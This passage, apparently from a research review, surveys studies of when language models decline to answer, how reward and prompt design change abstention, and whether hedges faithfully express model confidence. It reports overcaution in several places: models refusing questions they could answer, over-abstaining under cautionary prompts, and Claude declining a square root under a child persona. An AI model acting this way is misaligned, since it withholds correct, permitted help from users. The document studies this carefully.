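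Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 point and varied the reward r for declining. By the same reasoning as in the threshold rule, answering then pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They tested two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions with four options:

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
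|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The rewards help explain Granite's collapse. Before training it got 46.8% right, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, while declining everything earns 0.3. At that accuracy, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by declining every question. Qwen started at 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn 0.35, slightly more than declining everything. Even so, with the highest reward, trained Qwen gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than the untrained model did when it could also decline.

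On MATH problems, the Granite model had the opposite trouble. It declined only 0.03% of them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it declined none afterwards. Jha and colleagues then tried adding a step before this training, fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of answers were "I don't know". With this step, the model declined 39% of the problems, but it answered only 35% correctly, compared with 66% without the step. Wrong answers were 26%, compared with 34%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so many of these figures have a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

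### Training a separate answer selector

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a third approach, which leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a selector to decide which of its answers to release. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and graded all 8,000 by exact match. They then trained a copy of the model with a small add-on to predict each answer's grade from the question and the answer.

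The baseline was the calibrated filter described earlier, which uses the untrained model's own judgment of whether its answer is true. The researchers calibrated the selector's scores in the same way. The results below are averages over required confidences of 65% and 85%. The score is the one behind the threshold rule, and a model that always declines earns 0.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Errors among answers | Score |
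|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released about 26 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 for the filter, without releasing more wrong ones. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released almost nothing. At 65%, coverage was about the same, but the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% with the filter to 16.2% with the selector. The improvement held in all three training runs. Fitting the filter's original score to the same 8,000 grades didn't help, so the gain came from learning a better way to judge answers rather than from extra calibration data.

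On NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter on average, but it scored below a system that always declines. It ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well (AUROC 0.79), but its probabilities, like the filter's, didn't carry over from TriviaQA. Among the answers it released as at least 65% likely to be right, 45.7% were wrong by exact match.

Wording also affects this result. After the researchers corrected the grades they had reviewed by hand, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it did worse than declining to answer. The selector's training labels also came from exact match, so it may have partly learned to recognize answers phrased like the reference answers. The same corrections hardly changed its advantage on TriviaQA, but they covered only a small part of the answers.

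The reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours in total, compared with 2 hours for the selectors, and none of the four versions beat the filter on TriviaQA. One likely difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that when all eight sampled replies are answers, raising the required confidence lowers every reward by the same amount. Training then subtracts the average reward, which cancels the change. The model learns directly about the penalty for errors only from questions that get a mix of answers and abstentions. The runs used only 504 questions each, so they don't contradict the better results of TruthRL, which also had a language model as its grader.

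### Caution that depends on the instruction

Declining is easy to learn. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, one model's errors dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy began to climb only after the error rate levelled off, so stopping training early would have produced a model that had learned to decline but not to answer better.

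The caution can also disappear when the prompt changes. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model seems to have learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize such questions unprompted. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. They tested only questions with no answer, and a model's caution about facts it doesn't know may be more or less robust.

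Instructions are also a weak way to adjust a trained model's caution. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on several penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points when a separate model was trained for each penalty. For now, an operator who needs different levels of caution for different users would do better to train several models, or to pass one model's answers through a selector with an adjustable threshold.

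## Prompt experiments and measurements inside the network

If a prompt invites a model to say "I don't know" and it does, the model may lack the answer, or it may be reacting to the invitation. Researchers can test this by removing the invitation and checking whether the model's answers are correct. They can also measure or change what happens inside the network before it replies.

### Adding "Unknown" to logic questions

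*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Each question lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Half come from FLD, a synthetic dataset whose questions can require up to 20 steps of deduction, and half from FOLIO, which uses more natural language.

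When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding it to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation".

The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", within 6.2 points. In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever it is called. But in their FLD prompt, they still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". The odd word was the only label left for the third category, so it was reasonable for the models to choose it. A stricter test would also have removed "undetermined"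 from the instruction.

This wording may also explain why the four-option questions barely changed. In a logic question, "Unknown" can be the right answer, because some sets of facts neither prove nor disprove a conclusion. It is therefore a plausible answer for a model that fails to find a proof. One FLD question asks whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts, and answering it takes a chain of five of them. GPT-5.4-nano found the chain when the third option was absent, but missed one link and chose "Unknown" when it was included. That is closer to a logical error than to declining because an answer may be wrong.

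The models' explanations are consistent with this. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too hard or because the facts were insufficient. For 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions, the models answered that the facts were insufficient. The researchers interpret this as models denying an ability they have, but a model that had wrongly concluded that no proof exists would give the same explanation. The models also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions where it was correct, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately.

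### How many known answers were lost

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues removed the option and asked the abandoned questions again. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses. If it knows a share k, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

so k is 32%. The "Unknown" option would then have cost about 11 known answers per 100 questions.

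The average could also come from a model that leans towards the right answer on every question but is never more than 66% sure. In that case, someone who requires 75% confidence would want all the answers withheld. The second prompt also gave the models extra help, because in it the researchers told them to pay more attention and said that the question could be "reasoned out".

The first run suggests a smaller loss. Per 100 questions, the models chose the option 34.5 times and gave 19.8 fewer right answers. If they did equally well on the remaining questions in both runs, they had originally got about 57% of the abandoned ones right. That gives a k of 15%, or about 5 known answers lost per 100 questions.

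The same formula applies to the whole set of questions. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share it knows is twice its accuracy minus 100%:

| Model and questions | Right without "Unknown" | Estimated share known | Right with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
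| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

In every row, accuracy with "Unknown" is within 4 points of the estimated share known. The drop in accuracy is therefore about what we would expect if the option mainly removed lucky guesses. But the option could also have removed some known answers, with the remaining lucky guesses making up the difference.

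Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD the clearest evidence that "Unknown" answers don't reflect genuine uncertainty, because the model chose "Unknown" more often than it had originally answered correctly. But when they made it answer the questions it had abandoned, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The results may not carry over to the public versions of these models, because Ling and colleagues used copies on a partner company's servers and report that these copies performed very differently from the public versions. Among small Gemma 4 models, those trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than those trained only to predict text, but this difference mostly disappeared in the two largest sizes.

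### Prompts that permit or urge declining

Factual questions are a better test of missing knowledge, because "I don't know" isn't one of the possible right answers. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* tests nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. When allowed to leave the answer blank, the models replaced 17.4% of their wrong answers with expressions of doubt, but only 9.5% of their right ones, so they had some ability to choose which answers to withhold. At these rates, a model that starts with more than about 65% right would still lose more right answers than wrong ones, because it has more of them.

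Stronger encouragement to decline can remove many right answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. They then added an option to decline, warned that some questions might have no correct option, and advised that it's "better to be safe than sorry". With these changes, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones. Every question did have a correct option, so the warning probably caused some of the loss.

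GPT-4o's token probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right than its choices about when to decline. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Assuming the bell curves used earlier, using a threshold on those probabilities to decline the same number of questions could have left answers that were about 94% right, compared with 69% for the answers GPT-4o chose to give. It was more likely to decline when its probabilities were low, but the relationship was loose.

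Small changes in how a prompt offers abstention can affect how often models abstain more than the stated penalty for an error does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the models to decline if their confidence was below 75%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention.

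With the added line, one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold. When Moon told it never to abstain, 32% of its answers to those 483 questions were right, so the line had suppressed about 155 correct answers. Moon also calibrated each model's judgment of whether its own answer was true and applied the 50% threshold outside the model. On average, this external filter let through about 33 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 6 for the prompt. The filter had an advantage because Moon had calibrated it on graded answers to the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on another dataset with a 75% threshold, it did worse than the prompt.

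Other models decline too rarely. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they could abstain and that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 made almost no difference. The test used mathematics, medical and science questions, so it doesn't directly contradict Moon's results on factual recall, but in both experiments the number in the prompt had little effect on the models' behavior.

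A warning about errors can help when a question has no answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made about half of a set of exam questions with images unanswerable, for example by hiding part of the image. They then added a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers:

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, before → after | Right on answerable questions, before → after |
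|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |

Claude's loss of one point is within the margin of error. Both models still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt improved abstention without making it reliable. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried having a second copy of the model check each answer. With this check and the original prompt, Claude declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell to 38.2%.

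Earlier messages in a conversation also affect abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points when the supplied evidence was neutral. A confident earlier message from the assistant lowered Gemma's by 31.9 points. But the user was also asking for confirmation, so some of the extra abstentions may have been refusals to confirm a claim the evidence didn't support.

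### Reading the network layer by layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that final conversion to earlier layers to estimate roughly which token is most probable at each layer. Like the semantic entropy probes described earlier, the logit lens reads the network without changing it.

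Ling and colleagues used the logit lens on three versions of Olmo-3-7B. Offering "UNKNOWN" as an answer raised its score relative to "PROVED" and "DISPROVED", mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the log-odds rose by 5.4 in the version trained only to predict text, 11.7 in the version trained on example replies, and 0.6 in the version that went straight to reinforcement learning. This suggests that fine-tuning on examples strengthens the tendency to choose "UNKNOWN".

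The researchers also argue that the middle layers preserve the correct answer and the later ones override it. The evidence for this is weak because they measured the rise of "UNKNOWN" but, as they acknowledge, didn't read a true-or-false answer from the middle layers. Some rise is also expected whenever a prompt adds a word to the permitted answers.

An entailment classifier labeled 40.6% of the models' written reasoning on abandoned questions as supporting the correct answer and 37.4% as supporting the opposite one. This difference is small enough to be chance, so their analysis of the reasoning is also inconclusive.

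### Steering a model towards answering

Both the layer readings and the link between GPT-4o's probabilities and its abstentions are correlational. To test cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activity inside Gemma 3 27B, using a method called activation steering:

1. They recorded the network's activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to declining, and on 25 where the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly.
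2. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gave a direction in the network's internal numbers.
3. They added or subtracted this direction while the model processed 500 other questions.

At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the direction subtracted and 7.0% with it added. Accuracy among answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones with the direction added. Around half of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. The model had been withholding many answers it could have given correctly, along with about as many errors.

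The intervention shows that this direction affects the decision to answer, but it is less clear whether the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent a plain preference for answering.

### The commit-or-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether a model answers or says it doesn't know. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to give the kind of reply whose first token had the higher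 score.

They then attached a dial, running from closed to open, to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each block that further processes each token's information. An optimizer adjusted the dials to favor answering when a question had an answer and declining when it didn't. One run also pushed all the dials towards open, and another pushed them all towards closed. A component counted as promoting answers if its dial stayed open despite the push to close it, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed closed despite the push to open it. The two groups together typically made up about 5% of the components. Those that promoted answers were mostly in earlier layers, so the signal to decline tended to arrive after the signal to answer had built up.

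Amplifying either group moved the decision as expected. The table shows the average results at amplifications of up to three times:

| Intervention | Declined answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify components that promote answers | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify components that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each intervention reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much like moving a threshold. The results of removing components fit this pattern less well. Removing those that promote answers switched far more decisions from declining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). These components seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question as well as push it to answer.

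A small classifier trained to read the circuit's activity decided better than the model when to answer. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with the model's 32.0%, and also answered somewhat fewer unanswerable ones. The network therefore contains information about answerability that the model doesn't fully use when deciding whether to answer. But the 32.0% includes questions the model would have answered wrongly, so not every refusal lost a correct answer.

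### The default "can't answer" pathway

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal computation. The second network's units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers traced how strongly each feature contributed to the next token.

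"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a group of "can't answer" features that the format of a conversation with an assistant switches on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for well-known people and topics suppress them. The model replied that it couldn't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, but answered "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

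The tracing describes a simplified copy of the network, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the model itself. Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made it give uncertain replies. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the network's normal activity.

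A switch that responds to familiar names can fail when the model has learned about the person but not the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer.

The company's researchers also found a case where a model declined a question it could answer correctly. When the system prompt was about a preschool student and the model was asked for the square root of 27, it replied that this was a problem for grown-ups. Without that prompt, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3. The researchers traced the reply partly to the role of a child, which strengthened features for "I don't know".

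## Studies of answers that state their doubt

A system can give an answer with a stated level of confidence instead of declining. "Sotorasib probably targets KRAS G12C" gives the reader a claim to check, while replying "I don't know" withholds right answers along with wrong ones. This works only if the hedge reflects how likely that particular answer is to be right and readers act on it.

### How to measure whether a hedge is faithful

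Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed that the doubt in an answer's wording should match the doubt in the model's own distribution over meanings. They called this faithful response uncertainty, later shortened to faithful uncertainty. To measure it:

1. Split the reply into separate claims.
2. Sample 20 more answers to the same question. The model's confidence in a claim is 1 minus the share of these answers that contradict it.
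3. Have a second language model rate how decisive the wording is. The rating is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the reply.
4. Take the difference between decisiveness and confidence for each claim, ignoring its sign. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average difference.

Suppose a model writes "Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C". All 20 new answers agree that it is a cancer drug, but ten name KRAS G12D as the target. The confidences are 1 and 0.5. Without a hedge, the decisiveness is 1 for both claims, so the faithfulness is

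1 − (|1 − 1| + |1 − 0.5|)/2 = 0.75

If the reply instead says that the drug "possibly targets" KRAS G12C, the decisiveness of the second claim drops to about 0.5 and the faithfulness rises to 1. Hedging the first claim as well would lower faithfulness back to 0.75, because needless doubt lowers the score as much as missing doubt does.

Step 2 has to compare the meanings of the answers. If it counted different wordings as disagreement, the earlier answer about refineries, which has eight equally likely phrasings, would get a confidence of only about 0.125. A model trained to match that number would learn to express strong doubt about an answer whose meaning never changes.

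Checking for contradiction is also a looser test of agreement than the two-way entailment used in semantic entropy. Yona and colleagues describe a model that says Obama was born in "Hawaii" half the time and in "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half. Two-way entailment treats these answers as different, but they don't contradict each other, so the confidence is 1. The same goes for "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB example. The procedure compares each sample only with the claim, so the order of the samples doesn't affect the result, whereas it can in greedy clustering.

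A drawback is that a sample counts as agreeing with details it doesn't mention. If a reply says 1 October 1998 and all 20 samples say only "1998", the confidence is 1, although no sample supports the day. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether each sample supports the claim. That fixes the date example, but less specific samples again lower the confidence, since "Hawaii" doesn't support "Honolulu, Hawaii".

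### A flaw in the summary score

To compare models, researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin and then average the ten results. This gives the conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness equal to its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the bins.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 as the cMFG for any random or constant level of expressed confidence, which is true of constant certainty but not of constant hedging. If every answer sounds 50% sure, the difference from the model's confidence averages 0.25 over the bins, so the cMFG is 0.75. Decisiveness drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 gives about 0.67.

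The usual objection to hedging is that a model could hedge every answer equally, which wouldn't help readers decide which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues reject such uniform hedging for that reason in their 2026 paper. Yet it gets a cMFG score that few real models have reached, so a score of 0.75 or less doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Alongside the score, researchers need to report how decisiveness and confidence correlate, or how varied the hedges are.

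### The case for answering with a hedge

The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues proposes faithful uncertainty as a way to avoid losing the correct answers that, in its simulation described earlier, are lost by declining. A faithful model would give all 100 of the earlier answers with 60% confidence, which a strict threshold discards, and mark each as only somewhat likely. The paper counts an error as a hallucination only if it is stated confidently, and treats a hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to check. It compares this to the way patients trust a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from guesses, even though the doctor doesn't know everything.

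The paper also argues that faithful hedging is achievable in principle, because it depends only on information inside the network. A model that would answer KRAS G12C half the time has to detect that frequency, but it doesn't have to work out whether KRAS G12C is the right target.

Matta and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence can predict whether an answer is right much less well than agreement among its sampled answers. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 SimpleQA questions. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with a given answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.825. The confidence percentages the model stated when asked had an AUROC of only 0.559, because nearly all of them were close to 100%.

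But "the model's own state" may not be a single quantity. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three ways of estimating internal confidence to the same written reasoning and got different results for how faithfully the reasoning expressed that confidence. The confidence a model expresses can match one estimate but not another.

Hedging also doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. A laboratory that requires 75% confidence still can't rely on answers that are 60% likely to be right. The advantage is that each reader can apply their own threshold or check the answer before using it. Under the scoring rule from the section on thresholds, a reader who acts on those 100 answers scores −15 if they need 75% confidence and +10 if they need 50%. With equal numbers of both readers, hedging scores better than declining only if more than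 a third of the readers who need 75% heed the hedge and don't act on the answers.

That calculation assumes that 60% agreement means a 60% chance of being right. Faithful uncertainty doesn't require this, and most chatbots are overconfident after preference training. In 2024, Yona and colleagues gave two reasons for defining faithful uncertainty without reference to accuracy. If a model's confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, calibration would require it to hedge them all equally. And a model that had absorbed a conspiracy theory would have to express doubt about it despite high internal confidence, which would misrepresent the model's state.

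The second reason is weak from the point of view of readers, who mostly want to know whether the answer is right. If graded questions show that answers with 90% agreement are correct 70% of the time, an operator can serve readers better by choosing words that convey 70% confidence, although the metric would count this as unfaithful.

### How faithful models were, and what prompting achieved

The 2024 experiment tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Natural Questions and PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised it to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but no other model scored above 0.59. Even with the instruction, the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some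 doubtful ones without a hedge. The instruction to hedge also increased the share of questions they declined from 1% to 10%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request for hedges, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Across datasets, average decisiveness was only weakly related to average confidence, with rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the models.

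The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and list examples of hedges. On PopQA, these prompts raised the cMFG score of GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75 and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to about 0.73, with little change in accuracy. Prompts that listed the hedges but omitted the description produced half to four fifths of the gain, depending on the model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from hedging more, which raises cMFG even when the hedges carry no information.

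Human judges preferred the new answers to ones produced with a simple instruction to hedge in 83% of comparisons. The comparisons didn't include plain answers, so they don't show that people prefer hedged ones.

Methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy don't necessarily help. Two of the three that Liu and colleagues tested reduced cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 papers in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better, but *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, which tested seven such models, found no improvement from reasoning training alone. Prompts that had worked on other models also didn't work on these seven. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models.

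### Training a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on their own answers with suitable hedges added. The training needs no reference answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. For each answer, count how many of the other nine contradict it.
3. Turn the resulting confidence into a phrase. Above 0.9 the phrase is "certain", from 0.55 to 0.7 it is "likely", from 0.4 to 0.55 "possible", and at 0.1 or below "impossible".
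4. Have another language model work the phrase into the answer, or add it in a sentence at the end.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

For OLMo 2 13B, the results were:

| Version | cMFG on PopQA | PopQA right | Natural Questions right | TriviaQA right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
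| Trained, hedge worked into the answer | 0.78 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.73 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The hedging phrases varied widely, and only about 7% of the replies used "possible", so uniform hedging can't explain the score of 0.78. The score was nearly as high on Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), although the model was trained on neither. It is therefore less likely that the model only learned a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, which is a risk Yona and colleagues raise.

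Training reduced the number of correct answers by at most 3.6 per 100 questions compared with the ordinary prompt, a far smaller drop than refusal-aware tuning caused in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The labels used to train hedges could become outdated in the same way, since a phrase that matches the model's doubt before training may not match it afterwards. But when Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, the distribution over meanings had hardly changed.

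However, the accuracy figures make the replies look more useful than they are. One reply reads "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which, taken literally, denies the model's own best guess. On PopQA, 54% of the replies called their own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible". The grader only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the reply, so it would mark a reply right even if the reply denied the correct answer. A reader who believed such a reply would be worse off than one who was told "I don't know". "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but it's probably wrong" would express the same doubt without denying the answer.

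A trained add-on that outputs a number instead of a phrase did slightly better, with a cMFG of 0.81 on PopQA. Numbers would also let an operator choose the wording separately. In 2025, Ji and colleagues steered the network's internal activity towards more or less hedging. Liu and colleagues note that steering requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

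### Errors that stay confident

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a faithful reply states it with certainty. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them. That may be too pessimistic, because probes on hidden states detected many such errors in the stress tests described earlier. A system could use a probe to decide when to hedge an answer that never varies, but hedging it would lower the system's faithfulness score. Training only for faithfulness would therefore discourage a useful warning.

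Errors that a model makes consistently also get past an abstention rule based on semantic entropy, so they aren't a reason to prefer declining over hedging. They may make hedging riskier, though, because readers who get used to seeing hedges on doubtful answers may trust unhedged answers more, including the consistent errors.

### What readers do with a hedge

Another objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't proposing hedges for creative work, and that in a long text a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. This doesn't address short factual answers, where the hedge is a large part of the text.

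*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two studies in which an AI's apparent confidence affected how much people relied on it, and concludes that reliable hedges can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Yona and colleagues cite one of these studies, by Kim and colleagues (2024), as a sign that hedges in ordinary language can reduce overreliance.

Readers also have to understand the hedge as intended. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that the meaning of "I think" or "probably" depends heavily on context. Automatic ratings of decisiveness are also imperfect. Liu and colleagues compared them with human ratings of the same hedges and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own method and 0.21 for the 2024 method.

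Five experiments with 3,132 participants give reason to doubt that people will decline to answer a question when they can see an answer to it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that its advice would nearly always be wrong.

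In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments also graded the participants' answers. Averaged over these, the results without payment for accuracy were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 27.5% | 44.7% | 27.8% |
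| AI advice | 9.2% | 89.4% | 1.4% |

The advice replaced some right answers as well as abstentions. In the one experiment where the researchers measured confidence, the advice raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped only a little. Other participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Those with AI advice declined about 6% of the questions and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with less than 1 cent for those without it. Advice had an effect even when it appeared automatically, without participants asking for it. In that case, with no payment, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without advice.

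The prepared answers in these experiments all lacked hedges, so the experiments don't test hedging. The three answers about the pirates' ship were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, and the three about a character's pet were a monkey, a falcon and a dove. The researchers selected these answers, so the examples may overstate how much the model varied, but a faithful model whose answers conflict this much should have expressed strong doubt.

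Whether a hedge would have led people to say "I don't know" again depends on why they stopped. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, that a ready answer may make them less reluctant to commit to one, or that fluent text may cut short their own doubts. A hedge should help if the cause is trust, but may do little if the cause is the ready answer, since people can still copy it unless the AI declines to give one.

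Copying hedged answers can sometimes help, however. If people who got "I don't know" from the AI did as well as the participants without it, they would get 27.5% right and 44.7% wrong. If they instead copied hedged answers that were right 60% of the time, ignoring every hedge, they would get 60% right and 40% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, copying beats working alone whenever the answers are right more than about 41% of the time. For people who know this little about the subject, a system would do better to hedge its moderately doubtful answers and decline only when its best guess has less than about a 41% chance of being right.
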